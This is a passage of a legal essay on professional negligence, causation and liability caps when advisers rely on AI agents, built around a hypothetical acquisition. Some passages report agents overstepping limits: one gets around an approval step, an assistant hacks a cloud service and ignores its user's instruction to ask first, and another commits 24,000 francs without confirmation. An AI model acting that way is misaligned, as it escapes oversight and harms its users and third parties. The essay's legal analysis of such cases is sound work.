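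Many US states follow section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, reproduced in vLex's *Negligent Misrepresentation*. The section covers businesses and professionals who supply false information to guide others in a business transaction, if they fail to use reasonable care or competence "in obtaining or communicating" it. A research agent mostly obtains information, so careless use of one fits this wording well. The agent's lack of legal personality does not matter, because the firm supplied the information to the client.

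Section 552 protects only the person or limited group that the supplier of the information intends to guide, or knows the recipient intends to guide. It applies only to the intended transaction or a very similar one. In Bily v Arthur Young (1992), the California Supreme Court held that auditors are liable for general negligence only to their clients, but it allowed others to bring claims under section 552. A 1998 Massachusetts case in Harvard's *Economic Harm* is closer to the acquisition. Nycal bought shares in a company, allegedly relying on KPMG's audit report, and the company went bankrupt about two years later. Nycal lost because KPMG had not known about the purchase when it issued the report. New York, where the court decided Ultramares, is generally stricter.

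### Negligent ways to use AI

The Taskforce treats AI as a tool, so a professional must choose and use it with the same care as any other tool. Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* quotes several of the Taskforce's examples of likely negligence.

Problems can arise before the agent does any client work. An advisory firm may buy from an untested provider without proper enquiries, or fail to test whether the product suits the task. The firm would learn little about how well the agent sorts licence income from a general demonstration by the developer.

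A professional must also understand the tool well enough to explain, at least broadly, how it works. The partner should know whether the agent opens the contracts or works from a sales summary, and which errors it tends to make, but does not need to know the mathematics of a language model. Clyde & Co add that a professional who does not understand the tool will find it hard to argue that they used it with care.

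Breach of confidentiality is a separate wrong, which a firm can commit even if every figure in its report is right. The Taskforce considers it highly likely that solicitors breach their duty if they put a client's confidential information into an insecure system. In the acquisition, rival bidders could learn from a leak that the target is for sale or what the client thinks it is worth.

The Taskforce thinks that a professional who fails to oversee an AI system's output is likely to be found negligent. What counts as oversight depends on the context. The Taskforce's simplest example, reported in *Legal statement on liability for AI harms* (Hughes-Williams and Brain, 2026), is a barrister who uses AI to write submissions and does not remove the invented cases. It is much harder to say how many contracts a reviewer should open to check an AI agent's work.

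The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce recognised in its January 2026 draft that an unpredictable system can be difficult to vet and monitor. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*, the Taskforce expected that, depending on the context, courts would either accept that there is a limit to what professionals can reasonably do or decide that the professional should not have used AI at all.

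Those two responses lead to opposite results for the client. The second seems more likely where an important figure depends on the work and a person could have done it at a reasonable cost, as in the acquisition. The first makes more sense if the alternative was no analysis at all, for example because the target had millions of transactions and two days remained before the bid.

A firm that took care also needs to be able to prove it years later. Clyde & Co advise clinicians to record why they used a chatbot, what they asked it, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. A similar record would help the advisory firm more than a general policy on responsible AI.

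### Why telling the client is not enough

A firm may well have to tell clients that it uses AI, but in the Taskforce's view disclosure does not excuse careless work. A client who agrees to the use of an agent has not consented to carelessness. The client hired the firm because it could not do the analysis itself, so a contract term saying "we may use AI tools" does not help the client find the misread licence.

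A client deciding whether a target deserves a closer look might instead agree to buy a quick, unchecked table of revenue for a tenth of the price. If the client understands what it is buying, the firm does not breach the contract by leaving the table unchecked. The firm must still take care in the work it did agree to do, including choosing a suitable agent.

The explanation must be good enough for the client to make an informed choice. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin say in *New tech old law part 2* (2026) that professionals must competently explain the risks and benefits of each option, and that some clients may prefer to give up a benefit of AI to avoid a risk. For the table, the firm could say that agents often misread contracts, that nobody will open the large ones, and that the client should not use the result to set a price. The firm had no such conversation with the client in the acquisition,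 who paid the full 200,000.

### Negligence by not using AI

Refusing to use AI can also be negligent. Vos (2024), in *Damned if you do and damned if you don't*, told negligence barristers that claims were as likely to arise from a failure to use AI as from its use. The Taskforce, which he chairs, adopted the point and asks whether a reasonable professional of comparable rank or specialism would have used AI in that context.

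Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* gives the Taskforce's examples. A radiologist fails to use a system that is extremely effective at finding cancerous tumours and available at reasonable cost. An auditor fails to use AI to look for fraud in a business with too many similar transactions for people to review individually. A solicitor with many documents to review fails to advise the client to consider an AI-assisted tool.

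These are easy cases, and their conditions matter. The radiologist's system has to be both very good and affordable. The auditor has no practical way to do the job by hand. The solicitor has to raise the possibility of using AI but need not use it.

Claims that a professional was negligent for not using AI should be hard to win for now. Cripps' *When is it negligent for a professional to use or ignore AI* says that a professional is unlikely to be negligent just because AI existed and they did not use it. Vandercruyssen and Drawbell list good reasons not to use it, including confidentiality, cost, unreliability and the client's own instructions, but warn that a firm should think these through at the time rather than invent them after a claim. Bolam also protects professionals who are slow to change. In Bolitho, the view of three experts out of eight was enough, so a firm that still read contracts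 by hand could win even if most of its competitors had stopped.

Its protection would end once the refusal no longer made sense. Berz, a legal scholar at Oxford, would give doctors a duty to use or rely on an AI system only if it performed better statistically, their institutions endorsed it, and it was transparent enough for them to make informed judgments about individual patients. A similar rule would suit advisers, because a partner can learn very little about a particular contract from an average accuracy figure.

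### Better tools and worse reviewers

The standard of care changes with professional practice, and courts judge work by the practice at the time it was done. If the client sues in 2029 over a report from 2026, the court will compare the work with what competent advisers did with the agents available in 2026. Because the products change so quickly, both sides will need experts who remember that practice well or have good records of it.

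The standard of care will probably change one task at a time. Epoch AI, for instance, partly automates its chart-making but still found whole reports produced by AI below its own standard. A competent firm might soon rely on an agent to extract contract dates with little checking but still have an analyst judge whether customers are likely to stay.

Vos asked how a court would decide that an AI system with 99% accuracy is good enough and one with 95% is not, and observed that accuracy is not linear. In the acquisition, for example, an agent that is 95% accurate will misread 15 of the target's 300 contracts. If each error overstates revenue by 1,000, the client overpays by 75,000. An agent that misreads only one contract is more than 99% accurate, but if that contract is the 400,000 licence, the client overpays by 2,000,000. The firm should therefore ask how often the agent misreads the contracts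 that affect the price most.

Clyde & Co notice a tension between requiring human oversight and using a system that is more accurate than the human. If the agent misreads three of the 300 contracts, and a tired reviewer corrects one of them but changes five correct entries to wrong ones, the review increases the errors in the final table from three to seven.

A professional who suspects this should measure it first. When the firm tests the agent on old projects, it can compare the agent's work before and after review. If review makes the work worse, the firm should change the review process. Reviewers could be allowed to flag entries but required to quote the contract before altering one, and a senior colleague could settle disagreements about large sums. Burness Paull's *AI opportunities and professional negligence risks* suggests that when AI produces a lot of output, checking random samples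 may be more proportionate than checking everything, although a sample alone could easily miss the licence.

The Taskforce's view that oversight depends on context allows this approach. A firm with good test results and a record of its reasons could probably satisfy Bolitho without rereading every contract. It could even argue that requiring a review known to add errors would be illogical. A firm without its own tests would only be trusting the developer's accuracy claims, and human fallibility would be a weak defence.

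### A careful firm and an uncompensated client

The firm may do all of this properly and still send out a wrong figure. In English law, if nobody was at fault and no contract provides otherwise, "the risk of harm lies where it falls" (the Taskforce, quoted in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). In the acquisition, that means the client bears the loss. Clyde & Co describe the same problem for a patient whose doctor reasonably relied on a wrong AI output. The claim against the doctor fails, and the patient has to consider suing the developer or supplier.

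Changing the facts shows how this differs from using a junior. Suppose the licence contract does say that the customer will pay 400,000 every year, but the customer later cancelled the renewal by letter. The agent reads the letter, notes the cancellation and then leaves it out of the calculation. The firm has tested the agent well. The reviewer opens the contract, confirms the renewal clause and sees that last year's payment matches. The letter is one of several thousand documents in the log, and the court accepts that a competent reviewer would not have reread them all.

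If an analyst had read the letter and forgotten about it, that carelessness would have broken the firm's promise to the client to take reasonable care, however good the firm's training and review. The firm might also have been vicariously liable in tort if the analyst personally owed the client a duty. If the agent makes the same mistake, the client may recover nothing, because every person involved was careful.

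Wilsher does not obviously close this gap. It helps if the agent lacked the skill for the post, but this agent usually handles such letters correctly. A competent person who makes a careless slip is negligent, whereas the Taskforce's approach treats the same slip by competent software as the malfunction of a tool.

The client's best argument is in contract, where a firm generally cannot escape its promise of care by delegating the work. If a freelancer had forgotten the letter, the firm would probably be in breach, and the client would argue that the same should apply to the agent. The firm would answer that the agent is more like a measuring instrument, and that a surveyor who tests and uses an instrument properly is not careless if it gives one false reading. The freelancer seems the better comparison, because the agent was doing work that the client had paid the firm to do and that would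 otherwise have needed a person's judgment. But that comparison is hard to reconcile with the Taskforce's emphasis on AI as a tool, and an English court could decide for either side.

A contract could settle liability by promising a result. In the Taskforce's example, a developer that guarantees a level of accuracy is in breach if its system falls short, however careful the developer was. An adviser could make a similar promise to its client, though few would want to guarantee a revenue figure. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) explains that strict product liability under the UK's 1987 Consumer Protection Act is unlikely to cover most AI tools that professionals use, because they are not tangible goods, and the Act does not cover this kind of financial loss anyway.

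For now the gap is probably narrow, because agents still make enough mistakes that a firm will struggle to show that it missed an error in an important figure despite reasonable checks. The gap could widen as agents improve. If they become reliable enough that competent firms have good reason to stop checking some kinds of work, fewer clients will receive wrong figures, but those who do will find it harder to prove that anyone was careless.

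### The standard applied to the acquisition

In version A, the court would compare the junior with a competent analyst who sorts revenue for acquisitions, even if this was the junior's first month. Opening the contract behind a 400,000 sale is a basic step, like asking parents why they brought a child to hospital, so relying on the sales summary was probably negligent. The client would then have a good claim in contract, even if the junior owed it no personal duty.

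In version B, the junior reviewed the agent's report and missed the error. The review must meet the standard of a competent reviewer of such a report, and inexperience is again no excuse. If the review needed judgment that juniors do not usually have, the firm was at fault for giving it to one. On the original facts, a reviewer who opened the largest contracts would have found the error. The client should therefore win unless the firm can show that competent advisers would have used a different check that would also have missed it. If the error was as well hidden as the cancellation letter, the client could lose.

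The client has the easiest case in Version C. The firm sent out a 200,000 report without any check, and the Taskforce expects courts to find that failure of oversight negligent. Good test results would protect the firm only if they showed that the agent was reliable enough to work alone on figures this important, and the evidence from 2026 suggests otherwise.

The bank's chances depend less on which version occurred. The bank must first show that the firm knew the report would guide this loan and that relying on the report was reasonable. If it can, the firm owed the bank reasonable care too, and versions A and C look like breaches. In version B, the bank and the client would face the same argument about whether the review was good enough.

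## Proving the cause of an error and dividing the blame

In version B of the acquisition, the AI agent misclassified the sale and a junior analyst approved its report. If the client shows that the review was careless, it still has to prove that the carelessness caused its loss. The firm may also argue that the developer or the client was partly to blame.

### The client's proof in version B

Courts first ask whether the loss would have happened without the defendant's breach, which is known as the "but for" test. The client has to prove on the balance of probabilities that it would not have happened, meaning that this is more likely than not. According to Burges Salmon, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce generally sees no particular difficulty in applying this test to AI.

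The client first has to show what was wrong with the report. That is easy here because the report lists 400,000 as recurring revenue, while the licence contract shows a single payment. The client doesn't need to explain why the model made the mistake, just as it wouldn't need to explain why a human analyst misread a page.

The client then has to show that a competent review would have found the error. Opening the largest contracts would have revealed it. But if checking a small random sample would have been competent, the client loses on causation even if the junior opened no contracts, because such a sample would probably have missed the error.

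The client may do better by arguing that the firm was careless to give this agent the job in the first place. The court would then have to ask what would have happened if an analyst had done it, and a competent analyst would have opened the contract.

Finally, the client has to show what it would have done with the correct figure. If it would have paid 2,000,000 less or walked away, the error cost it 2,000,000. If it would have paid the same price, perhaps to stop a competitor from buying the company, the error cost it nothing. A valuation spreadsheet that multiplies recurring revenue by five would be excellent evidence for the client, and board minutes about beating the competitor would be good evidence for the firm.

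In the case in between, the client would have asked for a lower price but bought anyway if the seller refused. English courts can then award damages for the lost chance. The Court of Appeal took this approach in Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons (1995), in which a buyer had lost the chance to negotiate better protection in a takeover because of a solicitor's poor advice. If there was a 40% chance that the seller would have agreed to take 2,000,000 off the price, the client would recover 800,000.

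### What the firm had to foresee

A loss is generally not too remote if the defendant could foresee that type of harm, even if it came about in a surprising way. Contract law similarly limits damages to losses that the parties could reasonably have contemplated. Foreseeability also matters earlier in a negligence claim because, as IMDA's discussion paper explains, a defendant owes a duty of care only if it could foresee some harm to the claimant.

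IMDA gives the example of a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. The company using it may not have foreseen theft, but it could foresee that a trading agent might lose people money. On this view, existing law can deal with many cases in which agents behave unexpectedly. IMDA accepts that the line between the type of harm and the manner in which it occurs can be fine, and much depends on how broadly a court describes the harm, because "financial loss" is easier to foresee than "loss through theft by software".

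The misclassified sale raises no such difficulty, but IMDA's group disagreed about agents whose actions are harder to predict. One member described an agent that fixed a bug in a company's software and needed approval for the change from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way around the approval step. Such cases suggested that safeguards may not fully solve the problem. Some members argued instead that everyone in the business knows agents do surprising things, so companies that build and use them have foreseen and accepted that risk. How much freedom to give an agent is also a design choice.

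This argument has some force, but it is too broad. In the group's main hypothetical case, Alice asks her AI assistant to sign her up for a popular class. The cloud service that stores her card details is down for maintenance, so the assistant hacks into it. The hack disrupts the service and exposes other people's data, and identity thieves then steal from some of them. Knowing that an agent may do something unforeseen does not help a court decide which of these losses Alice or the assistant's supplier should pay for. The group recognised that foreseeability would remain a problem unless someone could define the type of harm more narrowly. It left open who should bear a loss that nobody could foresee and everybody had taken care to avoid.

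A defendant might also argue that the agent's own decision broke the chain of causation between the defendant's carelessness and the harm. Mandagere explains that the Taskforce compares an autonomous AI system to a child, whose limited autonomy usually does not break the chain, even when the child acts deliberately. APIL, an association of personal injury lawyers, warned that injured people could be left without redress if courts treated a system's learning new principles for itself as a break in the chain. The advisory firm could hardly use this argument, since its agent was sorting revenue as instructed.

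### When the "but for" test fails

The "but for" test can leave no one liable when several parties were careless. English law therefore has a principle called material contribution to damage, which Mishcon de Reya say applies where several parties breached their duties and contributed to a single harm, but no individual contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. The Taskforce sees no reason in principle why it should not apply to AI.

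*What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) repeats the Taskforce's example of two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system, that negligently release equal amounts of waste into a river and together push pollution above a threshold. The example is not ideal, because if both releases were needed to cross the threshold, each would already pass the "but for" test.

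Suppose a client will buy a company only if its recurring revenue is at least 3,000,000. The true figure is 2,600,000, but three advisers, each studying a different part of the business, carelessly overstate it by 200,000 each. The client sees 3,200,000 and buys. Without any one adviser's mistake, the total would still have been 3,000,000 and the client would still have bought. So none of the advisers caused the purchase under a strict "but for" test, though all three may have under a material contribution test.

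In Version B, the loss required both the agent's error and the failure to catch it. The careless review therefore passes the "but for" test without this principle, even though the agent made the first mistake.

The Taskforce also considers a more generous rule, from Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services (2002). Workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after several employers negligently exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could show scientifically whose asbestos was responsible. The House of Lords held that it was enough for the workers to prove that an employer had materially increased the risk. Mandagere quotes the Taskforce's suggestion that the "black box" nature of AI might lead a court to approach causation differently where nobody can show what would otherwise have happened. But courts have kept the Fairchild exception narrow, and a company that overpaid for an acquisition is in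 a very different position from a worker with mesothelioma.

The client would rarely need Fairchild against the advisory firm anyway, because a judge can easily decide whether a person who opened the contract would have noticed the single payment, even if nobody ever learns why the model misread it. The model's opacity is a much bigger obstacle to suing the developer, because the client may have to show that different training or testing would have prevented the error. Members of IMDA's group pointed out that developers keep their code secret, and that seeing the code would not be enough because a model's behaviour also depends on its training data. There is no agreed standard for how much data is enough. Some members thought it nearly impossible for a claimant to pinpoint what had gone wrong, while others saw a familiar problem of evidence that the common law could resolve gradually.

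Experiments can fill some of these gaps, as the Taskforce points out. An expert could give the agent the same files 100 times with the firm's original instruction, and 100 times with an added instruction to open every large contract. If the agent misclassified the licence 30 times in the first set and twice in the second, the better instruction would have prevented about 28 of every 30 errors. That would be strong evidence that the poor instruction caused this one. However, the expert would need the same documents and the same version of the model, which the developer may have withdrawn by the time of a trial.

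### Inferring carelessness from the error itself

Under the doctrine of res ipsa loquitur (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), a court can infer negligence from an accident of a kind that ordinarily happens only when someone in the defendant's position has been careless. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) proposes applying the doctrine to AI systems, and notes that it proved useful in the litigation over Toyota cars that suddenly accelerated.

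Ramakrishnan proposes a "malfunction doctrine" based on the same idea. In a US negligence case, a claimant who produces no evidence of breach can lose before the jury considers the case. Under this doctrine, proof that a model had clearly malfunctioned would be enough evidence of breach for the jury to find for the claimant, though it would not have to. He also mentions a stronger version in which the developer would have to prove that it was not negligent.

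Ramakrishnan offers two definitions of a malfunction by a model: doing something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, or violating a clear expectation of safety. His central examples are chatbots that encourage users to kill themselves or confirm a psychotic user's delusions. He argues that victims in such cases may struggle to find expert witnesses, because many independent experts used to work for the AI companies, may still own shares in them, or depend on them for access to their models.

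He acknowledges that the proposal gives claimants less reason to investigate the developer, since they could reach a jury without doing so, and that private lawsuits have exposed dangerous products in the past. He still thinks it unfair to make an injured person with a good claim bear the burden of informing the public.

Ramakrishnan's doctrine would do little for the client in the acquisition. Misreading a contract is nothing like a crime, and the error rates of leading models suggest that careful developers also release products that make such mistakes, so the error is weak evidence that the developer was negligent. It is better evidence against the advisory firm, because a false entry for one of the largest contracts suggests that the reviewer never opened that contract. But he designed the doctrine for claims against developers, and it would help prove only breach, so the claimant would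 still have to prove causation.

In *Presumptions of AI Malfunction*, Hiller and Sewell propose that courts presume a malfunction when an advanced, opaque AI system makes consequential decisions about individuals. The developer or vendor could rebut the presumption. Hiller and Sewell apply it to discrimination, which is even less like a dispute between two businesses over a revenue figure.

### What a log can prove

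Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, sets out a framework for what the paper calls "agentic torts", in which the main evidence is the log of everything that passed between people, the agent and its tools. A court would look for the step that did the harm and ask four questions about it:

- Had a person given the agent an overall goal?
- Does a recorded chain of sub-goals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
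- Was the step within the agent's stated capabilities and permissions?
- Was the step so risky that the agent should have asked for confirmation, for example because it was irreversible or legally significant, and did it ask?

The questions work well for an incident the New York Times reported in March 2026. A man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He could not pay that amount, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The log in such a case would show a clear connection between the goal and the sponsorship, but no confirmation of a large financial commitment.

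These questions help much less with the misclassified sale. The firm set the goal, the agent read the sales summary to reach it, the agent had permission to do so, and reading a summary is not risky. None of these answers suggests a problem, yet the figure is false. For research errors, Yao relies instead on the rules for professionals who take specialist advice. If the product presented a guess as a retrieved fact, with no source or sign of doubt, the developer may be partly at fault. If users didn't follow the product's instruction to verify the output, they are mainly at fault.

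The client would learn more from the log by tracing the figure to its source. Suppose the log shows that the agent opened the sales summary, never opened the licence contract, and entered 400,000 as recurring revenue. Suppose also that the firm's document system shows that the junior had the report open for six minutes and looked at no contracts. These records would prove much of the client's case without anyone having to understand the model.

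When the log does not reveal the cause of an error, the agent's "chain of thought" may not reveal it either. This is a running explanation in ordinary language that many models write as they work. IMDA warns that the model generates this text in the same way as its other output. It is not a direct record of the computation and may leave out steps that mattered. If the agent wrote that it had confirmed the annual payment in the contract, the client should check whether the log shows that the agent opened the contract.

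Alice's case shows how an agent's chain of thought could mislead a court about causation. She had told the assistant to ask before taking any high-impact action. In its chain of thought, the assistant wrote that it would normally have consulted her, but she was asleep and the class might soon be full. IMDA's group considered whether this showed that a better instruction would have made no difference, because the assistant would have ignored that too. It might, if the text is accurate, but running the assistant again with a better instruction would be a more reliable test.

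Some firms will have an incomplete log or none at all. Yao would allow a court to assume the worst about the missing records, or to shift the burden of proof to whoever controlled the logging. English courts already judge the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically when the defendant's breach has made the claimant's case harder to prove. One example is Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company (2010), a case about a seaman's hearing loss in which the employer had failed to measure the noise on its ships. According to Mandagere, the Taskforce thinks a court could take the same approach if a developer should have recorded certain inputs, or a professional should have recorded a decision about whether an output was reliable. The client would first have to show that the firm ought to have kept the record.

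### Dividing the loss

More than one party may have caused the loss. Suppose a court finds the advisory firm 60% responsible for the client's 2,000,000 loss, the developer 30% and the client itself 10%. The client's share reduces its damages from 2,000,000 to 1,800,000. The example assumes that the developer owed the client a duty of care, which is doubtful for a purely financial loss.

Under several liability, also called proportionate liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the firm owes 1,200,000 and the developer 600,000. Under joint and several liability, the client can collect the full 1,800,000 from either, and whichever pays can then try to recover the other's share. The client gets the same total under both rules if both defendants can pay. The table shows what the client would get if the firm were insolvent and paid nothing.

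| Rule | Client recovers from the developer |
|---|---|
| Several liability | 600,000 |
| Joint and several liability | 1,800,000 |
| Joint and several liability only for a defendant with at least 51% of the fault | 600,000 |
| Any fault by the victim bars the claim | 0 |

In England, each party liable for the same damage is generally liable for all of it, and the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 lets a party that pays seek a contribution from the others. US states use all the rules in the table. Some have a compromise rule that reduces damages for the victim's own fault but bars the claim once the victim's share reaches 50% or 51%.

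In England, a claimant's carelessness normally reduces the damages rather than barring the claim. Mishcon de Reya reports the Taskforce's example of someone who uses AI to plan a driving route and follows it despite knowing that it is hazardous and that a safer route exists. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin expect the result to depend heavily on whether the user was a business and how far the user verified the output.

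The client in the acquisition has a good answer to a charge of carelessness, because it paid someone else 200,000 to do the checking. Its position would be weaker if its own finance team had read the licence contract and said nothing about the single payment.

Few laws specify how to divide fault between companies that build AI and companies that use it. Colorado passed one in May 2026 (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*). It replaces the state's earlier AI Act and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Courts will have to determine developers' and deployers' relative shares of the fault, but only in claims under the state's anti-discrimination law, and only if certain automated technology materially influenced a consequential decision. A rejected job applicant might therefore be able to use the rule, but not a company that overpaid for an acquisition because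 of an agent's faulty analysis.

### Where mock jurors put the machine's share

The percentages above assume that a court divides fault only among people and companies. Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens when ordinary people want to blame the AI system too. They recruited 199 US adults with at least a bachelor's degree through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and asked each to judge two of four invented cases. In one, scammers used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. In another, a man gave a friend with kidney problems a weight-loss plan from a chatbot. The other two involved an author's leaked manuscript and an AI system that deleted business data.

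The experiment had three phases. In the first, participants divided fault among the victim, the person who used the AI system, the company that supplied it and the system itself. In the second, they learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and divided the fault again among the other three. In the third, they learned some rules for turning fault into money and divided the fault once more, with a calculator showing what each party would pay or receive.

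Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one. Participants blamed it much more often for the leaked manuscript (40% of responses) and the deleted data (37%) than for the fake kidnapping (16%) or the weight-loss plan (10%). Nguyen and colleagues had written the manuscript and data cases so that the supplier also helped cause the harm. Participants who thought of everyday AI systems as having minds were barely more likely to blame the AI system.

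Three participants who had originally given the victim 10%, the supplier 40%, the user 35% and the AI system 15% reassigned the blame differently in the second phase. One added the AI system's 15% to the supplier's share. Another spread it roughly in proportion, which left the victim with 12%, the supplier with 47% and the user with 41%. The third gave the victim 25%, the supplier 30% and the user 45%, so the supplier ended up with less fault than before. If a jury in the acquisition raised the client's share from 10% to 25%, the client would lose another 300,000.

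Nguyen and colleagues call this shift "blame leakage", and its measured size depends on where the AI system's share should have gone. If all of it should have gone to the supplier, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI system (73%). It went to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. If participants should have increased the other three shares in proportion, blame leaked in 26 of 95 responses (27%). The second figure is the fairer measure of bias, because the first counts participants as biased even if they kept the other three shares in the same proportions as before.

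Even the lower figure may be too high, because some participants may have changed their answers after simply reconsidering the task. Every participant learned between the first two phases that the AI system could not bear fault, so no comparison group repeated the task without that information.

The third phase tested whether jurors would adjust their findings to get the victim paid. Some participants learned a rule with a sharp cut-off, such as one that gives nothing to a victim with 50% of the fault. Only 10 of their 258 responses crossed the cut-off, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had not learned such a rule. Across all the rules, the estimated shift in the victim's favour was 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). One participant lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as before. Those who crossed a cut-off and explained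 why cited the facts of the case and never mentioned the money.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators should make careless suppliers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable. That would protect a victim when the user owes most of the damages but has no money. It would not help a victim who bears the blame instead.

None of the four cases involved professional research, so the percentages do not apply directly to the acquisition. The man whose data the AI system deleted had ignored two emails recommending backups, whereas the client had hired an expert. In the acquisition, the user is the advisory firm that sold the report. Any blame shifted from the AI system to the user would therefore fall on that firm, and the client would lose nothing as long as the firm could pay. Real jurors also hear lawyers' arguments and discuss the case with each other. In England, a judge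 would normally decide a claim like this without a jury.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer had 2,000 US adults read about a doctor whose treatment decision harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the recommendation. When the system recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more leniently than doctors who rejected it. When it recommended non-standard care, participants showed no similar leniency toward doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care.

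This suggests that an adviser takes some risk by overruling an AI agent that has classified revenue in the conventional way. It is less helpful to the junior in version B, because the doctors knew what the system recommended and chose whether to follow it, while the junior never noticed there was a decision to make.

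## Passing the loss to developers, clients and insurers

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system it uses to penalise welfare recipients who miss job-search obligations. Deloitte's report, published in July 2025, cited books and papers that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) explains how the errors came to light. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed a citation to a book he had never heard of, attributed to a professor at the university but outside her field. He alerted the media, and in August the Australian Financial Review asked Deloitte about four of its sources.

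The government later released a letter in which Deloitte (2025) explained what had happened. The team had used a tool based on ChatGPT to analyse the system's code, with the department's consent. Near the end of the project, the team had also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's own AI platform, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. Deloitte mentioned the department's consent only for the code analysis.

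Deloitte had trained everyone on the team to check AI output against its sources. A review corrected some errors but missed others. The case is therefore closer to version B of the acquisition, where a reviewer missed the agent's error, than to version C, where nobody checked.

Deloitte replaced the report with a corrected version and agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. It said the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations. Barbara Pocock, an Australian senator, thought Deloitte should return the whole fee.

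### Why a refund may not cover the loss

Unlike damages, a refund depends on what the client paid rather than what the client lost. If the advisory firm in the acquisition refunded its entire fee of 200,000, the client would still be 1,800,000 short. If the client had paid in four equal instalments and the firm refunded only the last, the client would get 50,000.

A refund may have been worth more to the Australian government than a lawsuit. If the department would have made the same decisions with correct footnotes, it lost little beyond the time its staff spent dealing with the errors. To recover more than that in court, it would have had to show that a false citation led it to make an expensive decision.

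Other clients also can't learn much about their legal rights from the refund, because Deloitte settled the matter privately and no court decided whether it had been negligent. Even if a claim had succeeded, the damages might have been capped. In the footer of its letter, Deloitte mentions a scheme under Australia's professional standards legislation. These schemes limit the damages that members of a professional body have to pay, and in return the members must carry insurance and manage their risks.

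*Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a similar case in Canada. The province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid nearly $1.6 million for a 526-page report on its health care workforce. The Independent, a local news outlet, found that the report cited invented papers and credited real researchers with work they had not done. Deloitte Canada stood by its recommendations and said it had used AI only to support a small number of citations. As of late November 2025, there was no public information about a refund.

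The Canadian errors look more serious because the report drew conclusions about cost-effectiveness from some of the invented papers. If the province spent money on a programme because of such a conclusion, it might have a real loss to claim for.

### Caps, disclaimers and reliance clauses

A cap on an adviser's liability may be a fixed sum or a multiple of the fee. If the advisory firm capped its liability at three times its fee, the client could recover 600,000 and would bear the other 1,400,000. Many caps apply to the total of all claims from the same job, so if the bank that lent part of the price also had a claim under the contract, it and the client might have to share the 600,000.

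A disclaimer denies responsibility for part of the work. The firm might state that it has not verified the target's own figures, or that an AI agent prepared a table and nobody checked it. English courts judge such a clause by its effect, whatever its wording. Some clauses only describe the job, such as one stating that a table is unchecked when the client knew this and paid a low price for it. A clause that takes back a promise the client paid for is an exclusion of liability, and a court can refuse to enforce it.

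A reliance clause specifies who may rely on the report and for what purpose. If the report is "for the client's sole use", a lender will struggle to show that the firm took on responsibility to it, so lenders often ask for a reliance letter, in which the firm accepts a duty to them. The letter usually applies the same liability cap.

### Where the law restricts these clauses

In England, the main restriction is the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, which lets a business limit its liability for financial loss from negligence only if the clause is reasonable. The court considers the circumstances at the time of the contract, including the parties' bargaining power. If the clause sets a maximum sum, the court also considers whether the business had the resources to pay more and could have bought insurance.

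The facts of St Albans City and District Council v International Computers Ltd (1996) are close to those of the acquisition. The council used the company's software to count residents before setting a local tax. The software overstated the population, so the council set the tax too low and lost money. The trial judge put the loss at about £1.3 million, but the contract capped the company's liability at £100,000. The judge refused to enforce the cap, partly because the company was far richer than the council and had £50 million of insurance. The Court of Appeal agreed about the cap but reduced the damages.

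The supplier did much better in Watford Electronics v Sanderson (2001). The buyer was dissatisfied with a computer system and claimed about £5.5 million. The contract limited the supplier's liability to the price of the system, roughly £105,000, and the Court of Appeal upheld the limit. Both sides were experienced businesses that had negotiated the deal, and the judges thought courts should usually let such parties decide for themselves who bears a risk.

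A client that is buying another company and has its own lawyers looks more like the buyer in Watford. A court would probably uphold a cap that the client had negotiated, especially if the firm had offered a higher one for a higher fee. A cap equal to the fee would be easier to challenge if it were hidden in the standard terms of a firm with 10,000,000 of insurance.

The same Act can apply to disclaimers aimed at people outside the contract. In Smith v Eric S Bush (1989), a surveyor valued a modest house for a lender and disclaimed responsibility to the buyer, who relied on the valuation anyway. The House of Lords held the disclaimer unreasonable. It left open whether a similar disclaimer could be reasonable for expensive commercial property, where buyers can afford their own survey. A bank lending millions for an acquisition can likewise afford its own checks.

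US courts generally enforce liability caps between businesses, with exceptions that vary by state. New York's courts, for example, do not let a party use a contract to escape liability for gross negligence or reduce it to a token sum. This exception might help the client in version C, where nobody had read the report. But gross negligence requires something close to recklessness, and a firm with good test results could argue that it had reason to trust the agent.

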